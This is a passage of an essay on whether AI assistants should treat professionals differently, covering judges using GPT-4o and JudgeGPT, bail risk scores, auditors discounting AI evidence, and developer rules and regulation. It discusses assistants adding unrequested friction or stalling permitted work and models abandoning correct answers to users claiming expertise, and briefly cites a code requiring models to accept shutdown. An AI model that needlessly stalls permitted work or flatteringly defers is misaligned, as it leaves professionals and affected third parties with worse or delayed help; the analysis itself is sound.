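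GPT-4o was not a perfect formalist. It still upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent pointed towards reversal, although that precedent was only persuasive, not binding. It also worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full texts did not fit into its memory. The judges had only an hour, and few of them decided each version of the case.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A language model learns about judging largely from what judges write, so it may learn the reasons they give and miss other influences on their decisions. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but its decisions still did not depend on which defendant was in the case. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version.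 A judge who asks such an assistant how colleagues would see a case may therefore get a confident but uninformative answer.

Models also differ. Posner and Saran found that Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident case, while the older GPT-4o avoided the damages cap much as the judges had. A court that replaces one model with another could change the advice its judges get on the questions where the law leaves room for judgment.

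### What judges did with risk scores

Many US judges have received simpler machine advice for years. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without payment.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the same instrument in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing.

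| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation when the judge had not seen it | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Decisions that matched when the judge had seen it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Usual direction of disagreement | Recommendation harsher than the judge | Judge harsher than the recommendation |

Seeing the recommendation increased agreement with it by about 6 decisions in every 100, but judges in both places still often disagreed with it. In Utah, when the instrument recommended release, judges imposed cash bail in about 80 percent of cases if they could not see the recommendation and in 72 percent if they could.

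The Dane County judges seem to have lost no accuracy by resisting the instrument's recommendations. The recommendations made no significant difference to how often judges misjudged a defendant's later behaviour. Following the instrument automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges.

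Such comparisons are hard even though reoffending is a matter of fact, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done outside. Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate exactly, because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation.

A judge can't decide whether to set bail from a forecast of rearrest alone, even a perfect one. Imai and colleagues point out that a high risk of rearrest after release doesn't show that bail would help. Bail would prevent some defendants from committing a crime, make no difference to others and increase the risk that a few offend. The decision also depends on how bad it is to jail a person unnecessarily compared with failing to prevent a crime. An assistant can inform the forecast, but the judge and the legislature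 must weigh those harms, so the assistant should keep the forecast separate from that judgment in its reply.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them. They find no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts that judges in Virginia gave young defendants lenient sentences despite high scores and used the scores less over time.

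Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, which they could read about in the case reports. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is weak evidence of whether someone will misbehave. To help distinguish these two kinds of override, an assistant could ask a judge who disagrees with a recommendation which fact it leaves out.

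Judges may not resist a conversational assistant as firmly as they resist risk scores. A judge can ignore a risk score because it is only a number, whereas an assistant writes an argument in legal language, answers objections, and produces paragraphs that can go straight into the judgment.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest test of such an assistant took place in the trial courts of Pakistan, where judges are scarce: for every 100,000 people the country has not even two, while the European Union has 22. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages, and links the answer to them in footnotes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, to three groups:

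| | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work and check its answers |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Access alone led to little use. Judges with general training logged in about 10 times and sent 25 prompts, while those with targeted training logged in 56 times and sent 212.

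Court records exist only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. In a district with median exposure, where about 20 percent of judges had JudgeGPT and targeted training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. For the same increase in exposure, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1 percent of the average rate. The rise in resolved cases held up in every statistical check the researchers report, but the fall in appeals did not hold up in the strictest ones.

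The tool may not account for all of the rise. If the rise came entirely from the fifth of judges who had the tool, each of them would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases. Yet they reported no extra hours, and each sent only about 200 prompts over 40 weeks, or roughly one for every five cases at the average pace of 115 decisions a month. Still, a few prompts may have saved a great deal of time, or these judges' colleagues may have learned from them.

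The district comparison also can't separate the effect of JudgeGPT from the effect of the training. It uses judges who took the course in March and April 2024 and court records up to the end of that year, before the general-training and control groups started their courses in February 2025.

Appeal rates are even weaker evidence of whether the additional decisions were right. The records count appeals, not reversals, and it may take years before higher courts have decided enough cases to show a pattern. Many litigants with a good case for appeal can't afford one or are too tired to go on. Better prose could also discourage appeals, because a losing party who reads a fluent judgment may see no point in fighting it. A stable appeal rate is therefore some evidence against a sudden surge in bad rulings, but it can't rule out a modest decline in quality.

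Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model preferred the later judgment in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 percent for the control group. Language models may favour prose like their own, and judges with JudgeGPT had more AI-generated text in their judgments. But two experienced Pakistani lawyers, who did not know which judgment was which, agreed with the model's preferences 71 percent of the time. The lawyers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, which shows how much experts differ on what makes a good judgment.

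The chat logs are more useful for deciding how an assistant should behave. Nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input.

Targeted training led judges to ask JudgeGPT fewer open legal questions and to use it more for improving and summarising text. A model is more likely to invent answers to open legal questions, and those answers take longer to check. JudgeGPT's instructions were the same for everyone. They described it as a helpful assistant for all of a judge's work and told it to cite only the cases it had received. They did not tell it to withhold its view of the outcome or to challenge the judge's.

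### Where judges draw the line

US federal judges are more cautious users. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. About 62 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. With so few replies, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

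Thirty percent of the judges used AI for legal research. Only 4.5 percent (about five judges) said they used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8 percent (about two) to "make decisions", according to LawSites. These answers are hard to reconcile, since legal research exists to inform decisions. Judges may regard research as preparation, separate from the decision itself. But an assistant that selects four precedents out of forty has already influenced the result, and a judge who sees this as mere research may be less likely to notice that influence.

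One judge told the researchers about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited did not exist.

Official guidance for judges mostly covers which tasks they can give to AI and who is responsible for the result. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a version issued six months earlier. It applies to clerks and other support staff as well as judges, and the senior judges who introduced it stressed that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) adds that judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world, and should check its output against primary sources. The law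 firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* summarises the judiciary's advice that AI can help with summarising long texts and with administration, but that judges should not use it for legal research or analysis.

A US task force of judges, court executives and staff distributed interim guidance on AI to the federal courts in July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*. The guidance permits the use of AI and covers buying tools and keeping them secure, FedScoop reports. It leaves many of the details to the courts, and encourages them to define the tasks for which their staff may use approved tools, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to Senator Chuck Grassley. In a survey of judges, about a fifth formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted it, and a quarter had no official policy. Xavier Rodriguez,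 a federal judge in Texas who worked on the survey, told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI tools and training judges to use them (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*).

CDO Magazine (2025) links the federal courts' plans for stronger guidance to incidents involving two judges. In July 2025, one of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out that it misquoted earlier cases and misstated their outcomes. Neals later told Senator Grassley that a law student working in his chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against his policy, and that the draft had been released before the usual checks.

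The person using ChatGPT was therefore not the judge. An assistant that is more careful only when its user claims to be a judge would not have been more careful here. An assistant for courts has to assume that a binding decision may rest on its answer to a clerk's or an intern's research question.

### Both sides, and a verdict on request

For a judge with a contestable question, the assistant should by default set out the best argument for each side and leave its own verdict out unless the judge asks for it. In the car accident case, the judge might ask which state's law applies. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law that South Dakota's courts follow on this point, bears on the answer:

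> South Dakota applies the law of the state most closely connected with the case. The argument for Kansas is that both parties live there, and the trip began and was due to end there. The Restatement suggests that the parties' shared home state should usually prevail in that situation. The argument for Nebraska is that the crash and the injuries happened there. I can tell you which argument I find stronger if that would help.

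This reply leaves the weighing to the person whose job it is. It also suits courts, where the parties can answer each other's arguments but can't answer advice they never see. If the assistant finds an argument that neither side has made, it should say so, and the judge can then invite the parties to respond.

Presenting both sides can create false balance. If the same passenger had sued in Wyoming, Nebraska law would apply under the fixed rule, and an even-handed essay on Kansas's claims would mislead the judge. The assistant should first say whether the question has a settled answer and, if it does, give that answer plainly without waiting to be asked. It should do the same with anything else that can be checked, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the cited case, a binding precedent that the draft overlooks, or an arithmetic error in the damages. A judge needs to hear about such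 errors as much as a physician needs to hear about the potassium in the opening case.

A model's summary can also imply a verdict by giving one side three strong paragraphs and the other a weak one. That would be worse than an open recommendation, because the judge would have no reason to discount it. An operator could test for this by asking lawyers who have not seen the case papers to read the summary and guess which side it favours.

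If the judge does ask for a view, the assistant should give one. Refusing would achieve little, since the judge could open another app. As with a physician's diagnosis, the assistant's view is worth more if it was formed before reading the judge's. The medical trials leave it unclear whether people decide better when they record their own view before seeing the machine's, but judges have a separate reason to do so, because the record would help to show that the reasoning was theirs.

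When a judge uses a public chatbot, asking for more information creates a confidentiality risk that doesn't arise when a clinician uses a hospital's own software. A judge in England who answers questions about a witness may be disclosing confidential evidence. The assistant should ask about the legal issue without asking for names or identifying facts.

Help with drafting can hide the real grounds for a decision, though it looks safer than legal advice and the JudgeGPT training encouraged it. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy seems to have swayed the judges without appearing in their reasons. A judge swayed in this way can now ask an assistant for three pages of orthodox legal reasoning to support the result. The model will usually write it, and a higher court will then review an argument that had nothing to do with the decision. When a judge supplies a conclusion and asks for the reasons,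 the assistant should write them but also identify the weakest step and the strongest point on the other side. The judge may then find that the result can't be justified, which is one purpose of requiring written reasons.

No trial has compared judges who get a verdict from an assistant with judges who get only the arguments. The case for withholding the verdict rests on the purpose of a judgment, so it would hold even if judges reached the doctrinal answer more often when the assistant told them what it was. The case would be weaker for routine matters, such as calculating a filing deadline, where nobody values the judge's personal reasoning and delay does real harm.

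### Auditors hear from only one side

A judge hears two opposing parties attack the weak points in each other's case, while an auditor hears mainly from the company's management. Management prepared the accounts, knows far more about the business than the auditor does, and would usually like the auditor to accept its figures. The company also pays the audit fee and can look for another firm next year.

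Auditing standards therefore require professional scepticism. The international standard ISA 200 defines it as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement through error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. The auditor need not assume that management is lying, but should not accept management's explanation just because it is plausible.

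Auditors find it hardest to stay sceptical about estimates. Suppose a bank's management expects to lose $40 million on unpaid loans, and the audit firm's own model predicts a loss of $50 million. Both figures are estimates, so the auditor has to judge whether to press for an adjustment, and how large, in a meeting with people who can defend the lower number in detail.

In an experiment reported in *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors evaluated a complex estimate by management and received evidence that contradicted it. Those who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments to the estimate than those who believed it came from a human specialist at the firm. The difference was greater when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

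The experiment can reveal a problem without anyone knowing the true loss, because identical evidence should carry the same weight whoever supplies it. Strictly, it shows that auditors discount the AI's evidence, not that they underrely on it, which would require the AI to be right. But the discount favours management, the party auditors are supposed to treat with professional scepticism.

Giving a machine's estimate slightly less weight can change the audit opinion, and so whether investors hear about a problem. Suppose an error of $5 million or more would matter to investors in the bank, and the two estimates are $10 million apart. An auditor who closes 60 percent of the gap asks for an adjustment of $6 million, and can't sign a clean opinion if management refuses. An auditor who closes only 40 percent, because the higher figure came from a machine, asks for $4 million and can let the matter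 drop. These figures are invented, but auditors do work with thresholds of this kind.

The experiment predates ChatGPT and used a firm's specialised system, so auditors may treat a conversational assistant differently. They may also be more trusting in routine work, such as summarising a contract, where no client is pushing back. Still, the experiment found that auditors trusted AI too little, while most designers of medical assistants worry that clinicians will trust it too much. Warning auditors that AI can be wrong would probably make the problem worse by giving them another reason to accept management's number.

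An assistant for auditors should therefore disagree openly and early, and give its own figure. It should work out that figure from the underlying records before it reads management's explanation, since an explanation written to persuade the auditor can steer a model too. In the bank's case it might write:

> From the loan records alone, I estimate losses of $50 million, against management's $40 million. Most of the gap comes from management's assumption that house prices will rise by 4 percent next year, although they fell last year. What supports that assumption, apart from management's own forecast?

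The last two sentences help the auditor more than the first. The system's figure of 50 is a weak argument to take into a meeting with a finance director, and an auditor who can't defend a figure has a good reason to drop it. The auditor can challenge the house-price assumption without having to trust the AI. Management can also give a proper answer to that challenge, because it may have evidence that the assistant hasn't seen.

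Showing more uncertainty can harm an audit, because a range wider than the evidence supports helps the client. If the assistant says that losses will probably fall between $35 million and $65 million, management's estimate of $40 million is inside the range and the discussion may end there. ISA 540, the international auditing standard on estimates, allows auditors who develop their own range to include only amounts that the evidence supports. An assistant should follow the same rule and say which assumptions would have to hold for management's figure to be right.

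The assistant should not challenge auditors too much. A model told to be sceptical could find something suspicious in every invoice, and auditors would soon learn to ignore it, as clinicians do with excessive alerts. Auditors should also assess the assistant's output as critically as any other evidence, so that they judge a contrary figure by its support, whether it came from a colleague or a machine.

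Regulators have so far said more about responsibility and record-keeping than about how an assistant should talk to an auditor. In July 2024, staff of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, reported that firms were using generative AI mainly for administrative work and research and expected people to remain responsible for the results. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit, including how to document the use of AI tools. Its accompanying review found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

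That monitoring could start with the disagreements. If a firm recorded the assistant's original estimate, management's figure and the adjustment the auditor finally proposed, it could see how often its auditors ended up close to management's figure. It could also see whether this happened less often when a human specialist, rather than the assistant, had raised the objection.

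## Should professional status change the behaviour at all, and who decides?

"Treat professionals differently" is a poor instruction for an assistant because it doesn't specify what to do differently, and professionals' needs vary. A physician needs to hear about a dangerous drug combination, a judge with an open question needs the arguments on both sides, and an auditor needs a figure that management hasn't influenced. The instruction may also be unnecessary, since anyone would want to hear about a dangerous drug combination.

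### The case for a difference

The most important argument is that other people bear the consequences of a professional's errors, so the usual reasons for deferring to a user's choices don't fully apply. Anthropic distinguishes "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests Claude should still weigh. Operators and users are principals, and the patient in the opening case is a third party. Her interests give the assistant a reason to mention the potassium even if the physician asks only about the dose.

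But laypeople also make decisions for others. A father who measures out medicine for his child has less training than a physician, and no pharmacist checks the dose. The argument therefore supports having the assistant speak up whenever a third party is at risk, whether or not the user has a licence.

A different argument is that the law often expects the decision to be the decider's own. If an assistant supplies the conclusion, the judge or auditor may contribute little more than a signature. However, the law has long allowed professionals to take advice, as judges do from their clerks and physicians from their colleagues. The professional's duty is to understand the decision well enough to answer for it. That duty is a stronger argument for giving reasons the professional can test than for withholding an answer.

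Experts can also use blunter and more technical replies. In the opening case, the assistant could tell the physician:

> Avoid it. Hyperkalaemia risk with spironolactone plus lisinopril. Check potassium and creatinine, and choose another antibiotic.

If the patient asked the same question, the assistant would have to explain that hyperkalaemia means too much potassium in the blood, and it would tell her to call the prescriber or a pharmacist before taking the next tablet. The danger is the same in both replies, but the wording and the next step differ. Treating the user as a professional makes the reply shorter here, whereas asking for the physician's judgment first would make the exchange longer.

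A licence is only a rough guide to what the user understands. A dermatologist may need an explanation of heart failure drugs that a well-read patient doesn't need. A user who types "K 5.4, eGFR 38" (a potassium level and a measure of kidney function) has probably revealed more about their knowledge than a job title would.

The last argument is that a colleague with a wrong idea about a drug misleads only the few people who ask, while a model with the same wrong idea can mislead everyone who asks. Suppose 10,000 physicians each seek advice once, and the advice is wrong 2 percent of the time. About 200 get bad advice whether they ask colleagues or a model. If they ask 10,000 different colleagues, the mistakes will vary, and other people nearby will probably notice many of them. If all 200 mistakes come from one model's misunderstanding of one drug, a pharmacist who checks the prescription with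 the same model is likely to get the same wrong answer.

An advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a mistake for everyone at once after somebody notices it. The best response to repeated errors is therefore to monitor the model and have someone check important decisions without it. Asking each physician to think first helps only if many of them already know what the model gets wrong.

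### The case for treating everyone alike

An ordinary chat app can't verify a user's claim to be a physician. How much this matters depends on what the user could get with a false claim. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude be more forthcoming about maximum drug doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but warns that people may pose as doctors to get around its safeguards. A false claim could do harm in that case. But a balanced summary of a legal dispute isn't dangerous even if the user is only posing as a judge, so the assistant can provide it without verifying the claim.

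A bigger problem is that a rule based on professional status would miss professionals who don't identify themselves and the people who work for them. A rule for judges, for example, would not have covered the law student in Judge Neals's chambers. Recognising a professional can also make a model less accurate. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, models gave up correct answers more often when the person challenging them claimed to be a physician. Training a model to notice professional status might make this worse unless it also taught the model not to defer too much.

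Another objection is that an assistant owes honesty and calibration to everyone. If it openly corrects a physician but lets a patient's mistaken belief stand, it should correct the patient just as openly. This objection defeats the proposal that an assistant should express more uncertainty simply because its user is a professional. Suppose the assistant's warnings are right nine times in ten. If it reports 90 percent confidence, its Brier score is 0.09. If it reports 70 percent to make physicians check more carefully, the score worsens to 0.13, and physicians who discover the policy will learn to add the 20 points back. The assistant can, however, properly tell professionals more about the source of its doubt, because they can often order the test that would settle it.

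Unrequested friction can also be criticised as paternalistic. Strictly, paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, so an assistant that questions a prescription to protect the patient is no more paternalistic than a pharmacist who phones about it. But the question can still be condescending, and it takes time. Anthropic holds that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Delay can also harm third parties. Answering first might take a busy physician half an hour a day, which could be enough time to see two or three more patients.

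The hardest objection is that protecting human independence may harm patients when the assistant outperforms its user. Emanuel and his co-authors argued in JAMA that people can worsen the results of an AI that is better than they are. A physician's independence matters to a patient mainly because an independent physician may catch the assistant's errors or keep the skills needed when the assistant is unavailable. The first benefit shrinks as the assistant improves, and nobody has yet shown that physicians preserve their skills by giving their own answer before seeing the assistant's. In medicine, an assistant should ask for the physician's judgment first only where tests show that doing so leads to better decisions.

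This argument doesn't fully apply to courts, where greater accuracy doesn't make up for losing the judge's own reasoning. Auditors are somewhere in between. Investors want an opinion independent of management, and an assistant threatens that independence only if management's explanations have shaped its answer.

### Status, stakes or the operator's instruction

An assistant could change its behaviour in response to the user's professional status, the stakes of the decision, or an instruction from the operator. Each of these triggers works well in some cases and badly in others.

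Take a nurse who opens a general chat app and asks how fast she can give 40 millimoles of potassium chloride through a drip in a patient's arm. She doesn't mention her job. A good reply might be:

> It should usually be given no faster than 10 millimoles an hour through a vein in the arm, so it will take at least four hours. Giving it faster can stop the heart, and needs heart monitoring and specialist supervision. The order and your hospital's protocol need to be checked before you start.

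If the assistant changed its behaviour only for users who state their professional status, it would miss her, because she hasn't stated hers. Asking for her credentials would delay an answer she needs, and the assistant couldn't check what she typed. But the stakes are obvious from her question, and the same reply would suit anyone else who asked it.

Suppose a judge asks only for a summary of two briefs before a sentencing hearing. The assistant should consider what its own answer could change. A summary that leaves out the defendant's best argument could affect the sentence, so the assistant should take extra care to make the summary complete and even-handed. If one brief misquotes a precedent, it should add a sentence saying so. An assistant that responded to the judge's status might ask the judge for a provisional view of the sentence, which has nothing to do with the request. An assistant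 that responded to the stakes of the whole case might do the same, because somebody may go to prison.

Suppose a retired doctor writes that his sister takes lisinopril and spironolactone, and that her physician has just prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. He has real expertise, but he can't change her prescription, so he isn't making a binding decision and it would be pointless to ask him to record a treatment plan. The assistant should explain in technical terms that the combination can raise her potassium to a dangerous level, and advise him to have her call the prescriber or a pharmacist before she takes the next tablet. It should also give its reasons in full, since some of what he learned in practice may be out of date.

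| | User's status | Stakes of the decision | Operator's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in a general chat app | Misses her, because she doesn't mention her job | Works, because the infusion could kill the patient | None, so the developer's default applies |
| Judge who asks only for a summary | Invites questions that don't help with the summary | Works if the assistant considers what the summary itself could change | Works if the court has specified what a summary should contain |
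| Retired doctor asking about his sister | Treats him as the decider, which he isn't | Works, because the combination could kill her | None, so the developer's default applies |

The stakes are the best guide to whether the assistant should volunteer an objection. The user's professional status still helps it choose its words and work out who can act on the advice. An instruction from the operator is the best way to set the order of work, such as whether staff record their own view before they see the assistant's.

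The time spent on asking first depends heavily on what triggers it. Suppose clinicians at a hospital ask 1,000 questions, of which 100 concern decisions that could do serious harm. If the assistant asks for their judgment every time, and each request takes the 92 seconds estimated from the Everett trial, the requests take almost 26 hours in total. A trigger based on stakes might recognise 80 of the 100 serious cases and fire by mistake on 90 of the other 900. The assistant would then ask 170 times, which would take a little over 4 hours.

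That trigger would also miss 20 serious cases. The misses would matter less if the trigger controlled only the extra question and the assistant still objected to every danger it noticed. But a model can underestimate the stakes, for example when a question about a dose looks routine because the record leaves out the patient's kidney disease. An overcautious model may treat every prescription as potentially fatal.

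An operator can make the trigger more predictable by listing specific situations, such as prescribing a potassium-raising drug to a patient who already takes one. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate a model's judgment instead of giving it fixed rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. But it accepts that clear rules make more sense when errors are severe enough to make predictability critical. A hospital could set rules for the listed situations and leave the rest to the model's judgment.

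### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models must use judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The update organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The table compares its approach with that of Claude's January 2026 constitution.

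| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| User autonomy | Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants something done, but should then respect the user's wishes. | The model can point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but should not decide for the user. |
| Disagreement | Claude should give its honest opinion even if the user won't like it. | The model should approach questions objectively and not guess which view the user wants to hear. |
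| Uncertainty | Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. | The model should be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about. |
| Claimed credentials | A plausible claim can justify more latitude, but some claims are false. | The model should use context, including earlier conversations, to understand the user's intentions and preferences. |

The entries for OpenAI come from two accounts of its Model Spec update: Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position on autonomy as warning people who are about to do something foolish and then letting them do it.

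Anthropic and OpenAI both explain user autonomy with examples in which the user bears most of the consequences. In Anthropic's example, Claude disagrees with the way a user wants to fix a bug in their own code. In OpenAI's, a user wants to send an angry email they may later regret. But when a physician insists on prescribing a dangerous antibiotic, the risk falls on a patient who hasn't chosen to take that risk. A model that follows the examples too literally might object once and then help with the prescription as though only the physician's interests were at stake.

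OpenAI's value of care, under which the model should consider the circumstances of the people affected and follow relevant professional norms, comes closest to covering this case. But care can conflict with human agency when a professional has heard an objection and still wants to go ahead. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example about a binding decision would be more useful, particularly one where the professional's reason for going ahead is plausible but weak.

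OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an earlier update, from August 2026, in which the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In the opening case, the physician assumes that the patient has a bladder infection, although the record contains no urine culture. A model could respond to this unsupported premise by mentioning the missing culture, without knowing anything about the user's job.

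Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct focuses instead on keeping people in meaningful control of superintelligence. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task if they can't finish it within the rules. These requirements would do little to prevent a prescribing error, because a physician who approves everything the assistant proposes is fully in control of it but could still sign the wrong order.

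Claude's constitution doesn't cover how to protect a professional's judgment. Its examples about doctors and intensive care teams concern how much Claude may tell them, not whether it should ask for their view first or disagree with them more openly. The changes OpenAI announced in October and the Microsoft rules just described don't cover this either. None of these rules requires a model to show a professional more uncertainty than it would show anyone else. That last omission is sensible, for the calibration reasons given above, but the others leave operators to work out for themselves how to protect a professional's judgment.

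OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room for different rules for particular groups of users or specialised models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI reserved the power to vary some rules according to characteristics of the user, such as age. It could use the same power for verified physicians. Its release notes describe principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it added in December 2025. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access Claude models, and notes that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A model for hospitals could therefore follow somewhat different rules.

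### What a verified account can settle

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians, which requires users to verify that they are clinicians. At launch it was free to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. The nurse with the potassium question would have qualified only if she was a nurse practitioner, so checking licences solves the problem for only some of the professionals who make dangerous mistakes.

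Verifying a user's profession gives the assistant better reason to use technical language and to assume that the user can order a blood test. It doesn't show that the user knows much about the question or that a real patient is involved. A verified cardiologist may be preparing a lecture, checking a child's rash or asking about a pension, so it would make no sense for the assistant to ask for a provisional judgment in every conversation.

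Checking identity matters more when it controls access to dangerous capabilities. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for life sciences research that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations and their authorised users. An impostor could use it to get help that OpenAI wants to keep from the public. Checking matters less for a blunt warning about potassium, which is still good advice for someone who only claims to be a professional, even if the wording is unfamiliar.

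Verification is also possible without checking individuals, because a hospital already knows who can log in to its records. Releasebot reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models to organisations that build their own software. These models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. OpenAI says they do not replace professional medical judgment, which clarifies who is responsible but doesn't help the clinician judge. The hospital's software can help by sending the model the user's role, the patient's latest results and the kind of decision the user is making. An assistant could then respond to the stakes of that decision, which it can't learn from a verified account alone.

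### What the law asks of the software

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations to human decision-makers. They must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it or reverse it.

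High-risk uses include helping courts research facts and law and apply the law to a case. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk, but auditing company accounts is not on the list. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for listed uses, such as those in courts, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

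Article 14 doesn't prescribe any particular behaviour for an assistant. A provider could try to comply by offering a training course and an on-screen notice, but the AI-trained physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues still followed bad advice. To meet the clause's purpose, a provider would need to measure how often professionals switch to wrong answers, and change the design if they do so too often. It would also need to measure how often they reject correct ones, because a system that makes professionals suspicious of all its advice could satisfy a narrow reading of the clause and still lead to worse decisions.

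The Act's requirements depend mainly on what a system is for. A judge who uses a general chat app on a private phone can't count on the protections of Article 14, because the provider may never have intended the app for courts. If a court administration uses a general-purpose assistant for legal decisions, the administration may take on a provider's duties. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome. A company that sells summaries to judges might rely on this exemption, but a summary that leaves out one side's best argument can influence a judgment without recommending anything.

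US law approaches the same problem through the definition of a medical device. Under the 2016 statute, decision-support software falls outside that definition if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
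- It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation.

Software that advises clinicians faces lighter rules because clinicians are expected to catch mistakes that a layperson would miss. Recommendations to patients or their relatives don't qualify, so a company can't use this exemption for a product that advises the retired doctor about his sister. The reason for the lighter rules also disappears if clinicians can't check the answers, or usually don't.

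An assistant can help with the independent review by giving specific reasons. In the opening case, it could cite the interaction between the antibiotic and each heart drug, link to the passages, and say that the record contains no recent potassium result. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the statute, recommended that software identify missing or unexpected patient data. It also warned that automation bias is more likely when a clinician has to decide quickly.

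However, the FDA's test concerns what the software enables the clinician to do, and a clinician can review the basis of an answer and still be misled. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought they had found support for a wrong answer gave up their correct answer about two-thirds of the time. A smooth explanation with real citations might therefore satisfy the test while making clinicians more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Regulators could detect this by asking for trials with planted errors, as well as descriptions of how the software presents its reasons.

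### Dividing the decision

Nobody in the conversation represents the patient, the defendant or the investor. The professional may want a quick answer, the operator may want staff to handle more cases, and the developer may want a product that people enjoy using. It would therefore be risky to let any one of them decide alone whether professional status should change the assistant's behaviour.

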